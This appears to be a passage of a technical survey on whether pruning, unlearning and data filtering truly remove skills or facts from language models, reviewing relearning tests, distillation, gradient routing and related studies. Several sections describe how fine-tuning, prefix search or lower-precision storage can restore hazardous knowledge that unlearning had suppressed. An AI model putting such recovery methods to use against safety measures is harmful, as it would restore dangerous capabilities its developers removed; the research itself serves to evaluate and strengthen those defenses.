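Both versions that started with the original values did better than both that started from zero, so letting the pruned weights grow back did not make up for losing their values. Freezing the original values did little or no harm with 90% of the weights fixed on three easier tasks and up to 70% on three harder ones. What pre-training had stored in those weights therefore mattered more than the freedom to adjust them.

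Yin and colleagues call the damage irreversible, but they tested only fine-tuning on individual tasks, which uses far less data than pre-training. They also pruned the model before it had learned any of the tasks. Their results therefore show that pruning can remove knowledge a model needs to learn a difficult skill well, and that a fine-tuning dataset may be too small to replace that knowledge, even when the deleted weights can all be trained again.

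## Telling a restored skill from one learned again

Pruned models often regain a skill much faster than they first learned it, and it is tempting to conclude that the skill was never really removed. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The model had the skill before the removal and scored no better than a baseline afterwards.
2. After a little retraining, it scored well on examples outside the retraining data.
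3. The retraining data did not contain enough to teach the skill.
4. A similar model that had never had the skill would have learned it more slowly from the same data.
5. Retraining improved this skill in particular and did not simply repair a model that was bad at everything.

If all five hold, the model probably kept something it used for the skill. This doesn't show that the skill was never removed, because a surviving fragment can speed up learning even if the skill itself is gone.

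Most reports of recovery establish the first two premises and assume the rest. If the retraining data taught the skill, the recovery was ordinary learning. To rule this out, an experimenter can retrain on some of the removed facts and test on others that can't be inferred from them. Related knowledge may also have made the skill easy to learn, in which case a comparable model that never had the skill will learn it quickly too. If retraining repaired general damage, scores on unrelated tests will rise along with the skill, so the experimenter has to measure those scores before and after retraining.

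### A skill hidden by a few neurons

The clearest evidence that a model can stop showing a skill but keep the mechanism behind it is an experiment in which pruning brought the skill back. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) worked mostly with artificial tasks, so they knew what each model could do before they changed it. In their main experiment, a small transformer learned to count how often a given letter appears in a string. During pre-training, the letter was almost always *a*. They then fine-tuned the model to count *b*, using strings in which *b* appeared exactly once more than *a*, so the model could either learn to count *b* or keep counting *a* and add one.

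The model used the shortcut and gave the right answer for *b* only when the strings followed the pattern. Its accuracy at counting *a* fell sharply, so judging by its answers alone, it had lost its original skill.

Jain and colleagues then searched for the neurons whose deletion most improved the counting of *a*. When fine-tuning had used a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the old skill and made the model worse at counting *b*. They call such neurons a wrapper, meaning a thin layer of processing that changes the output of an older skill without altering the skill. Deletion adds no newly trained values, and the choice of which 15 neurons to delete can hardly encode a method for counting, so the mechanism for counting *a* must have survived fine-tuning.

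Linear probes trained on the residual stream after each layer could still recover the number of *a*s in most settings. They did noticeably worse only when fine-tuning had used the larger of two learning rates and *b* had been rare in pre-training.

In their relearning test, called reverse fine-tuning, they trained the model to count *a* again. For comparison, they also trained a model to count *a* after pre-training it to count *b*. The comparison model needed about 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy, and reached it only with the larger learning rate. Models pre-trained on plenty of *b* regained the old skill in 100 to 1,000 steps, but those pre-trained on little *b* took about 3,000. Pruning had revived the skill in this second group, yet relearning saved only a third of the steps. A mechanism can therefore be almost intact even when relearning is only modestly faster than learning from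 scratch.

Jain and colleagues repeated the relearning test on models that write short children's stories. They trained the models to stop writing plot twists, then to write them again. The control model's training data had never included a story with a twist. The table shows the share of stories with a twist, for the method that had suppressed twists best.

| Retraining steps | Twists suppressed, larger learning rate | Twists suppressed, smaller learning rate | Never saw twists |
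|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

All three models started at the same level, and the two that had once written twists did better early on. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up, so testing only then would have shown no sign of the earlier training. The percentages are all multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only 16 stories. If so, the 13-point gap between 44% and 31% is a difference of two stories. But the training loss is also evidence that the earlier training had a lasting effect. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the models that had once written twists and never got as low in the comparison models.

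In all of these experiments, fine-tuning had hidden the skill. Pruning can also hide a skill, as with the reasoning models that reached an answer and then failed to stop, but it can instead remove the weights the skill depends on. The wrapper result shows that a model can score zero on a skill it still has, but not how often this happens in pruned models.

### Retrain on some facts, test on others

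Reverse fine-tuning uses examples of the very skill under test, so it can teach as well as reveal. With facts, an experimenter can avoid this. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, begin with a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $\theta$ be the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method. The information is gone if

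$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Someone who examined the unlearned weights would then have no way to tell which answer the original training data had contained.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with a test. They make a model forget a set of unrelated facts, retrain it on four-fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth. Relearning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help a model work out when Juan Carlos became King of Spain. If the retrained model gives the right date for Juan Carlos, that date must have survived in its weights.

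The study used four sets of questions: the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, a filtered test of hazardous knowledge, and invented birthdays. Each set was split into fifths of 157 multiple-choice questions. The study tested three unlearning methods, mostly on Llama 3 8B. The first combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The second, RMU, disturbs the model's internal activations on unwanted text. The third trains the model on wrong answers. The strength of each method was set so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

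Retraining brought accuracy on the held-out facts close to its original level. Deeb and Roger report this as a recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

The recovery rate, which is the score after recovery divided by the original score, was at least 88% in every test. Unlike the recovered fraction used for pruned models, it doesn't subtract the score after removal. Suppose the original model scores 80% and the unlearned one returns to 70.4%, a recovery rate of 88%. If unlearning had lowered the score to 25%, the recovered fraction would be 83%. A model that recovered nothing and guessed among four options would still have a recovery rate of 31%. The result is strong on either measure, but the recovery rate slightly overstates it.

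The invented birthdays are the best test case because they allow a proper control. Deeb and Roger first taught the model random names with random years of birth, then had it unlearn them. They gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned the birthdays, and its accuracy on the held-out ones peaked at 31.2%, only a little above chance. That is the highest figure from any setting they tried, so it probably overstates how much the retraining data revealed about the held-out birthdays. No such control exists for historical dates, because every large language model has been trained on some history.

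They also tried the test on a model they knew still contained the information. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays dropped to 32%. Retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the rest back to 92%, so the test correctly detected the hidden information. Deeb and Roger warn that it could miss information in other cases, for example if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, so failing to recover facts does not prove that they were removed.

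### When the test supplies the answer

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the developers of RestoreLCC, argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that many relearning tests put new information into the model. They used a multiple-choice version of TOFU, a collection of questions about 200 invented authors. Their model, Phi-1.5, came out before TOFU existed, so it can't have known anything about these people. Yet fine-tuning it on 100 to 500 of the questions significantly raised its accuracy on the others.

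No knowledge had been removed from the model, so the rise could not have been a recovery. The model may have learned regularities in how the questions were written, such as which kind of option tends to be correct. The collection also has ten questions per author, so training and test questions may share authors unless the experimenter separates them. A researcher who saw the same rise in a model that had undergone unlearning could easily mistake it for evidence of hidden knowledge.

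Some tests search for a string of 100 tokens that makes an unlearned model answer correctly when placed before each question. Feng and colleagues estimate that such a string can encode about 1,500 bits. Each answer to a four-choice question takes two bits, so this is enough to hold the correct answers to 55% of a 1,300-question test, which take about 1,430 bits. Fine-tuning can store far more, since even a small LoRA addition contains tens of thousands of numbers. What a model can learn from retraining is therefore limited only by the content of the data.

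The form of the test also affects the result. In one comparison, unlearned models regained their accuracy when asked for the letter of the right option, but recovery was much weaker when measured by the probabilities they gave to the text of each option, especially after one of the two unlearning methods. Relearning also took fewer examples when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data.

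This criticism weakens Deeb and Roger's results on real facts, where one question could give hints about another, but it doesn't overturn their result on birthdays, because a model never taught the birthdays gained so little from the same training. Their tests also asked for answer letters, so they are better evidence that the information was in the weights than that the models would have used it in an ordinary reply.

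### Recovery through sentence form

Even when the retraining data holds no answers, it can share a topic or a form of question with the forgotten material. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made Llama-2-7b forget ten of the TOFU authors, then tried to bring back their full names. One retraining set had questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born or what they wrote. The other had questions asking for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the forgotten questions.

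The set with the same sentence form, which was about other people, worked much better. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, it brought names back within a few updates, while the set about the same authors brought none back, however long the retraining lasted. This is surprising, because the questions about the same authors often contained their names, sometimes next to their birthplaces.

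The control was a model that had never trained on the ten authors. It stayed at 0% throughout retraining on either set. A full name is also much harder to guess than one option in four, so the retraining sets are very unlikely to have supplied the names.

According to Yoon and colleagues, the names returned because unlearning had suppressed the words introducing them faster than the names themselves. Every forgotten answer began with nearly the same words, such as "the full name of the author is". Training on sentences of the same form made this opening likely again, and the model then produced the name. When they reworded the forgotten questions in many ways before unlearning, the names no longer returned after 50 steps of unlearning. This result fits their explanation, although the names may just have become harder to retrieve.

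A similar effect appeared in a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books. Retraining it on meaningless Latin filler restored its original answers about as well as retraining it on descriptions of Harry Potter. The filler can't have taught it anything about the books. However, the test measured how many words the answers shared with the original model's answers, so some of the increase in score could have come from a damaged model becoming fluent again.

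Retraining data may restore a pruned model's way of answering. If the model no longer produces the opening words of a worked solution, training it on solutions to different problems could bring its arithmetic score back. An experimenter can check this by retraining the model on text with the same layout but no arithmetic.

### Skills need a model that was never taught

Deeb and Roger say that their method doesn't cover skills such as coding. Facts can be independent of one another, but examples of a skill are solved in the same way, so a model that practises some sums should get better at others even if it could never add before. Doing well on held-out sums therefore shows that the model hasn't just memorised answers, but it doesn't show whether the model learned to add before or after pruning. The only good way to find out is to compare it with a model that never had the skill.

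In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) show how fast such a model can learn. They trained chess models on ordinary games but excluded replies to check from the loss, so the models read those replies without being trained to predict them. One of these models learned nearly everything about choosing a good reply except that it had to deal with the check. It put about half of its probability on moves that overlooked the check, but among the legal replies it ranked the move actually played highest in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for a fully taught model and 30% by chance.

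When Marosi and Antal restored the missing signal, the best-trained models reached a set level of skill with at most 0.10% to 0.78% of the data that a new model needed, or 3.1% to 7.5% counting warm-up steps that contained none of the missing examples. So a model can learn a skill it never had from less than a hundredth of the data a new model needs. A pruned model that regains arithmetic from 1% of its original training data may therefore be learning it again rather than recovering it.

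Marosi and Antal tested whether the models were simply quick at learning anything by teaching them an equally difficult rule in which the correct moves had scrambled labels. New models learned both rules equally fast, but the experienced models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled one, so their advantage came from knowing chess.

A never-taught control must also be about as good as the pruned model at everything else. Marosi and Antal found that a model needs much less data to learn a missing skill when it has made more general progress, which they measured by how well a fully taught model performs the skill at the same stage. Each logit of improvement in that performance, such as a rise from 73% to 88%, cut the data needed about tenfold in chess and web text and fourfold in strings that describe molecules. If the control is weaker overall, it will learn more slowly for that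 reason alone, and the pruned model will seem to have kept more of the skill than it did.

### Reading a pair of learning curves

Suppose a researcher has pruned the arithmetic neurons from a hypothetical model that scored 80% on sums before pruning. As a control, the researcher trains a second model on the same data with the arithmetic removed, then prunes it the same way. The two models do equally well on other tests. The researcher then trains both on the same sums and measures their accuracy on new ones.

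| Training examples | Pruned model | Never-trained control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 35% | 12% |
| 300 | 55% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 38% |
| 3,000 | 76% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 78% | 76% |

The pruned model reaches 55% after 300 examples, and the control needs 3,000. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers call this kind of advantage savings:

$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{\text{examples the pruned model needs}}{\text{examples the control needs}}$$

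The savings are 90% at 55% accuracy but only 70% at 76% accuracy, where the pruned model needs 3,000 examples and the control needs 10,000. Because the savings depend on the accuracy level chosen, it is better to publish both models' learning curves than a single number.

After 1,000 examples, the pruned model has gained 58 points and the control 28. Since the models differ in little besides the earlier arithmetic training, the researcher can conclude that this training left something useful behind. The pruned model's gain can't be split into exactly 30 points restored and 28 learned, because surviving parts can make each new example more useful. By 10,000 examples the curves have almost met, and the researcher can't use the pruned model's recovery at that point to tell what survived.

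The gap also doesn't show what survived pruning. It could be most of the old procedure, or just a good internal representation of numbers. The pruned model may also have learned a new method that uses whatever survived. In the grafting experiments, retraining the same region of a network produced nearly the same score on the original task but quite different scores on a related one. Comparing the recovered model's mistakes with the original model's on problems unlike those in the retraining data would help to tell an old method from a new one.

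If the two curves had coincided, the researcher would have no evidence that the skill survived pruning. It might still have survived, though, because retraining can make poor use of a mechanism that is still there, as happened with the letter-counting models.

Real savings can be much smaller than in this example. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes a speech model that learned German, then switched to another language, like a child adopted abroad. It later relearned German to 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps (95% confidence interval 12.3% to 16.2%) than models that had never been trained on it. The savings were 12.8% against a second control that had switched from a third language, which accounts for any benefit of changing languages at all. Swapping out the earliest layers reduced the advantage most, so a relearning test can also help locate what has survived.

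### Recovery of a damaged model

The remaining alternative explanation is that retraining repaired the whole model. To check for this, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured accuracy before and after relearning on the removed knowledge, on neighbouring topics that the model should have kept, and on general questions. The removed knowledge was hazardous, and they briefly retrained each model on similar hazardous text. These are some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B, with accuracy on the removed knowledge and neighbouring topics averaged over two subject areas.

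| Unlearning method | Target | Neighbouring topics | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.0% | 76.3% | 65.7% |
| RMU | 29.4%, then 56.8% | 55.0%, then 76.3% | 64.7%, then 64.6% |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.3%, then 56.5% | 38.8%, then 76.3% | 61.4%, then 64.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.7%, then 25.7% | 32.5%, then 32.5% | 26.8%, then 28.7% |

Relearning after RMU brought the target back almost completely but left general accuracy unchanged, so general repair can't explain the recovery. But the neighbouring topics also came back, which suggests that RMU had suppressed a whole field and relearning reversed this. The neighbouring scores are only approximate, because they move in steps of 2.5 points in one area and 5 in the other, and so probably come from about 40 and 20 questions respectively.

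These results don't rule out that retraining taught the skill again, because the experiments included no model that had never been trained on the material. Some indirect evidence against this comes from three other methods that left the model almost unchanged. After those methods, the same retraining raised target accuracy by at most 0.6 points. The retraining text evidently added little to an intact model's knowledge, though it might have added more to a model that lacked that knowledge.

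Gradient ascent had ruined the Llama model, which scored close to chance on everything both before and after retraining. The model was too damaged to answer, but results on the target alone could have suggested that the knowledge was gone for good. Ataee and Triantafillou recommend checking for general damage before counting resistance to relearning as a success.

The opposite mistake is to read a general recovery as the return of hidden knowledge. Gradient ascent also badly damaged a second model, Zephyr-7B, cutting its general accuracy from 60.4% to 26.3%. This time retraining raised target accuracy by 16.5 points, 55% of what the model had lost on the target. Taken alone, that looks like hidden knowledge returning, but some or all of the gain could have come from the model becoming able to answer questions again. Checking whether general accuracy also rose would help tell the two apart.

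The same objection applies to DistilBERT's recovery of place names, because pruning had damaged its ability to find names of every kind. Without a pruned control model that had never learned place names, the quick recovery doesn't show that the concept survived pruning.

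## When fine-tuning fails to bring a skill back

Two networks can give the same outputs and still differ greatly in how fast they regain a skill. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using language models of 100 million parameters. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities in both languages, until the two models' outputs were nearly identical. When they trained both models on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster.

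A third network was trained from random weights to imitate the same English-only model. It then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The result was the same in arithmetic, where the removed skills were multiplication and division. All three networks behaved alike before retraining, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from what remained in its weights.

A removed skill can also be slow to return because the weights are hard to change by training. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes a method that pushes the gates of chosen neurons to strongly negative values, where the gate function is nearly flat, so the gradients through those gates become tiny. A model treated this way could relearn a skill slowly even if most of the old mechanism were intact, so slow relearning does not prove that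 the skill is gone.

### Never teaching the skill

A developer can keep a model from learning a subject by filtering that subject out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this with hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their stricter filter dropped any document containing two or more terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A milder version passed flagged documents in the final phase to a small classifier, which put about half of them back. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, but it works only for someone training a model from scratch.

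The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to the filtered material, over ten times as much as models protected by the best existing methods applied after training. Their scores on that material did not rise at all after fine-tuning on encyclopedia text unrelated to biology. Fine-tuning on the same text quickly undid circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's activations on unwanted material. The text can't have taught the circuit-broken models the answers, so the knowledge was still in their weights.

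Filtering removed knowledge of the facts but left the ability to use them. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models performed well. Filtering also only approximates never teaching the material, because a filter misses some documents and related subjects teach part of it.

### Training a new network on the outputs

Lee and colleagues based a removal method on the behaviour of their third network. They first suppress the skill with an ordinary unlearning method, then train a new, randomly initialised network, the student, to reproduce the suppressed model's output probabilities on general training text. The student learns only from those probabilities. On Korean text they carry very little information about Korean, so the student has almost nothing to learn the language from, regardless of what remains in the suppressed model's weights.

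The student inherits any flaws in the suppression. MaxEnt trains a model towards uniform guesses on the unwanted material. In the arithmetic experiment, it left the model with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. With RMU, the figures were 62% and 6.8%. Students of the RMU model resisted relearning less well than students of the MaxEnt model, though still better than the RMU model itself.

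Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, computes

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is a set of random weights, $\alpha$ controls how much of the old model is lost and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the network is entirely random. The damaged network then learns from the suppressed model's outputs until it has regained at least 95% of that model's performance on the skills to be kept, or has gone through the training data once.

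Resistance to relearning Korean rose roughly in line with $\alpha$, while resistance to relearning arithmetic improved meaningfully only from about $\alpha = 0.55$. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched a model trained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80% as many training steps and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data, though the step count excludes the compute needed to run the suppressed model to supply the outputs. UNDO damages every weight and rebuilds only the wanted behaviour, so it doesn't depend on finding the right weights, as selective pruning does.

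The results on an existing model, Gemma-2-2B, were weaker. UNDO made hazardous knowledge slower to return, but it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

### Choosing where a skill will sit

Removing a skill is easier if the experimenter already knows which weights hold it. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) suggest that the pruned models of Lo and colleagues relearned so quickly because it is very hard to identify, after training, exactly which part of a network produces a skill. Cloud and colleagues instead decide in advance which weights each training example may change. Like the group-lasso penalty that Michaud and colleagues used, this concentrates a skill in part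 of the network, but it does so from the start of training and where the experimenter chooses.

The method replaces an activation $a$ with

$$a' = m\,a + (1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a)$$

where $\mathrm{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but passes no gradient backwards. With $m = 1$ the neuron trains normally. With $m = 0$ it contributes to the output as usual, but the example sends no gradient back through it. To remove a skill, Cloud and colleagues add extra neurons to some layers, limit how much the unwanted examples can change the original neurons there, and delete the extra neurons after training. A short round of fine-tuning on the material to be kept then repairs some of the damage.

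One experiment compared gradient routing, RMU and data filtering on a 28-million-parameter model that wrote children's stories. The unwanted stories were the fifth that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. The researchers retrained each model on 64 of these stories, then measured how far its loss on such stories stayed above the original level. When every unwanted story was labeled, the model trained on filtered data did best, and gradient routing did no better than RMU after accounting for the general damage gradient routing did to the model. When some labels were missing, gradient routing beat filtering, though it made the model worse at the other stories.

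One experiment routed 20 virology-related tokens to 80 neurons in each of eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion was not selective. After brief general fine-tuning and retraining on two biology examples, the increases were 0.18 on the biology text and 0.03 on the web text. This gap suggests that the deletion removed some knowledge of virology, but it is hard to say how much without a comparison to a model that never learned it.

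### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the point at which the mask applies. Blocking the gradient at a neuron's activation doesn't stop unwanted examples from changing its output weights, because their gradient arrives from the layer's output. Shilov and colleagues compute all the gradients normally, then zero those belonging to weights that the example may not change. They reserve some attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer for the unwanted material and treat three kinds of training text differently:

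| Training text | Forward run | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Whole network | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as wanted | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All weights |

In the second row, the rest of the network learns to work without the reserved weights. After training, the experimenter permanently sets those weights to zero.

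The larger experiment used a 254-million-parameter model trained on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. One of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons per layer were reserved. The model was then retrained on a mixture of biology and other articles until its loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model.

| How they removed biology | Biology tokens needed to restore the loss |
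|---|---|
| RMU, applied to a finished model | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Biology made up about 3.7% of the original training text, or roughly 137 million tokens. The masked model needed about two-thirds of that amount to catch up, while the RMU model needed a tenth. The masked model was also slightly worse at everything else, which could have slowed its relearning. To account for this, Shilov and colleagues also retrained models built on filtered data, whose original training they had stopped early at a similar level of general performance. The masked model took about as long to catch up as the one with only biology articles filtered out. It caught up faster at first, which suggests that some of its biology had been easy to recover.

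Masking also kept the model from learning much biology. Before the deletion, it was only as good at biology as an ordinary model after 15% of the training compute. With a looser mask, this figure was 70% before the deletion and 12% afterwards, compared with 5% for the simpler filter. The experiment with the default mask therefore partly tested preventing a skill from forming, and is weaker evidence about deleting a fully learned one.

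### Mislabelled data

Filtering fails quickly when unwanted text slips through, because the whole network learns from it. Cloud and colleagues predicted that routing would work better because of an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled examples first builds useful features in the reserved weights. Those features also reduce the error on similar unlabelled text, so the other weights have less to learn from it.

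Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the reserved weights, as expected from absorption, and larger models leaked less than smaller ones. But all the models were small, with 8 to 64 million parameters. The masking also required 5 to 6% more compute in the Wikipedia experiment.

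Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the test to models with up to five billion parameters. They gave each layer a small extra module for each unwanted subject (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp). Text on a subject always updated that subject's module but only sometimes updated the shared weights. On general text, a randomly chosen module was sometimes active, so that the shared weights learned to work with or without a module.

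The compute ratio is the fraction of an ordinary model's training compute that would produce the same loss. In 800-million-parameter models with all the data labelled, deleting a module gave about the same ratio on the unwanted subjects as filtering, and brief retraining brought back much less than it did after MaxEnt. With half the labels missing, the ratio was 0.60 for the modular model and 0.85 for filtering, so absorption helped but was far from complete.

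The modular models stayed close to filtered ones at every size tested. A simpler design with the same labels also stayed close. It trained a shared model without the unwanted subjects, then added each one as a LoRA. This is good evidence that keeping a subject out of the shared weights matters more than the method used to do it. Roland and colleagues ran the two largest sizes only once each. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied routing to unwanted behaviours, using reinforcement learning on models with eight billion parameters and supervised fine-tuning on models with 32 billion.

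### Does more selective unlearning last longer?

All of these methods need a new training run or a long repair. The progress report *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* argues that ordinary unlearning would last longer if it did less collateral damage. In its main example, training a model to stop completing "The capital of France is Paris" also weakens "The capital of Italy is Rome" about 75% as strongly. The training seems mainly to disrupt how the model processes the word "capital" in that context. If so, retraining on any other capital could repair that shared processing and bring back the Paris answer.

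The report's remedy is Disruption Masking, which changes a weight only if the gradient of the unlearning loss and the gradient of the loss on material to be kept have the same sign. If the gradients are 0.3 and 0.1, lowering the weight reduces both losses, so the method lowers it. If they are 0.3 and −0.1, lowering the weight would increase the loss on the material to be kept, so the method leaves the weight unchanged.

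*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) combines this rule with meta-learning, which repeatedly retrains a copy of the model during unlearning so that hidden parts of the skill resurface and can be removed. According to the progress report, the combination outperformed TAR, the best earlier method it tested, by 40%. That figure doesn't measure how close either method came to a model that had never learned the material.

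The report also lists methods that did not withstand retraining. One method, similar to the selective pruning of Pochinkov and Schoots, deleted neurons that were active on the unwanted task and inactive on others. Deleting individual weights by importance worked much better but still wasn't robust. The report describes these small-scale trials in only a line or two, but they suggest that choosing deletions well is not enough to make a skill slow to return.

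Later work found that a rule for individual weights is too fine-grained. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) mapped which weight changes made a model forget a reworded fact about France and which damaged a fact about Spain. The damage ran along whole rows and columns of the weight matrices. This can happen because a single unsuitable activation affects the gradients of an entire row or column. *RepSelect* (2026) reports the same pattern and finds that masking whole rows and columns prevents damage much more accurately than masking single weights.

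A fair test of selectivity has to compare models that have forgotten equally well, because stronger unlearning may also last longer. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) made this comparison for updates aimed at minor components, the directions that account for little of the variation in a model's internal representations. It compared models matched on accuracy on the unwanted facts, with similar loss on general text. After retraining, the models with the targeted updates recovered fewer held-out facts on both datasets.

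A commenter on the progress report, who had worked with Deeb on the held-out test for facts, questioned whether the retraining had gone on long enough. The commenter also suspected that meta-learning protects mainly against the kinds of retraining used during meta-learning, and expected large amounts of random noise, as in UNDO, to be safer when nobody knows what kind of retraining will follow. The report's team agreed to show longer retraining curves and adopt a test like Deeb and Roger's, and said that a newer version worked well without meta-learning.

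### Unlearning That Lasts

The most striking claim for a method that works on finished models comes from Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*. Their method, JensUn, trains a model to answer "No idea" to unwanted questions and to keep its original output probabilities on others. It measures both goals with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

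$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence. JSD has an upper limit, and it changes the model gently at first. If $q$ is the probability of the next word of the refusal, the total size of the gradient with respect to the model's final scores is $2(1-q)$ for KL divergence and $q(1-q)\ln\frac{1+q}{q}$ for JSD. At $q = 0.01$, these are 1.98 and 0.05. The retain loss has no gradient at the start because the model has not yet changed, so it can't counteract the large early steps that KL divergence causes. Singh and colleagues blame those steps for lasting damage to the model's general quality.

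One test of the unlearning method JensUn used 100 open questions about five events: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, the Cod Wars, the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa and the Battle of Talas. Each question was asked in many wordings, some preceded by other questions and answers, and a fact counted as forgotten only if every attempt failed. A second language model judged the answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 76% of the questions before unlearning and none after 200 steps of JensUn. Its accuracy on related questions that it should still answer fell from 60.1% to 56.0%.

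Singh and colleagues then retrained the models on unrelated facts, or on related facts from the retain set. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten questions for models that had first gone through 400 steps of unlearning.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on unrelated facts | After retraining on related facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 1% | 48% | 53% |
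| KL divergence | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 1% | 3% | 3% |

With only 200 steps of unlearning, JensUn's figure in the last column was 23%, so its durability depended on continuing the unlearning long after the model had stopped answering and its score had reached zero.

In a harder test, researchers retrained the JensUn model on the forgotten questions for two of the five events and tested it on the 60 questions about the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. In another test, they removed only the Salem facts and retrained the model on 2, 5 or 10 of the 20 questions. After 1,000 steps, it answered 0 of the remaining 18, 1 of 15 and 1 of 10. Storing the weights at lower precision, which can expose hidden knowledge, recovered nothing.

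Nine out of 60 is 15%, far below the original model's 76% on the full set. Deeb and Roger's unlearned models came close to their original accuracy on held-out facts, although their questions were multiple choice. Still, facts about Krakatoa can't be inferred from facts about Salem, so most of those nine answers had probably survived unlearning.

The other 51 facts may also remain in the model, masked by a refusal that retraining didn't undo. JensUn trains the model to refuse, and some of these refusals spread to neighbouring subjects. The model refused or broke down on 4.2% of the questions it should still have answered, and on 9.0% of those close to the Cod Wars. Singh and colleagues report no comparison with a model that had never learned these events, and they ran the held-out test only on JensUn. Removing more at once was also harder. When they increased the number of famous people to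 be forgotten from 10 to 20, accuracy on direct questions about them rose from 6.1% to 16.9%.

### Size, scope and retraining budget

Most of these studies removed a subject or a set of facts. Only the multiplication and division experiment removed a skill of the kind pruning studies usually examine, and it used a small model. Loss on biology articles or Lisp code measures how well a model predicts such text, which may be a poor guide to how well it can use the knowledge. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no method can cleanly separate abilities that overlap heavily.

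Every retraining test also ends after a limited amount of training. Roland and colleagues retrained models of all sizes on about half a million tokens. This was a smaller share of the data that larger models had learned from, which partly explains why removal seemed more durable in those models. They expect much more data would partly restore the unwanted abilities, even in filtered models. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found that none of the established unlearning methods it tested prevented relearning once the retraining was tuned enough.

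A network that can learn arithmetic once can learn it again from enough examples, even if it retains nothing from the first time. At most, removing the skill makes relearning it take as much training as learning it originally did.
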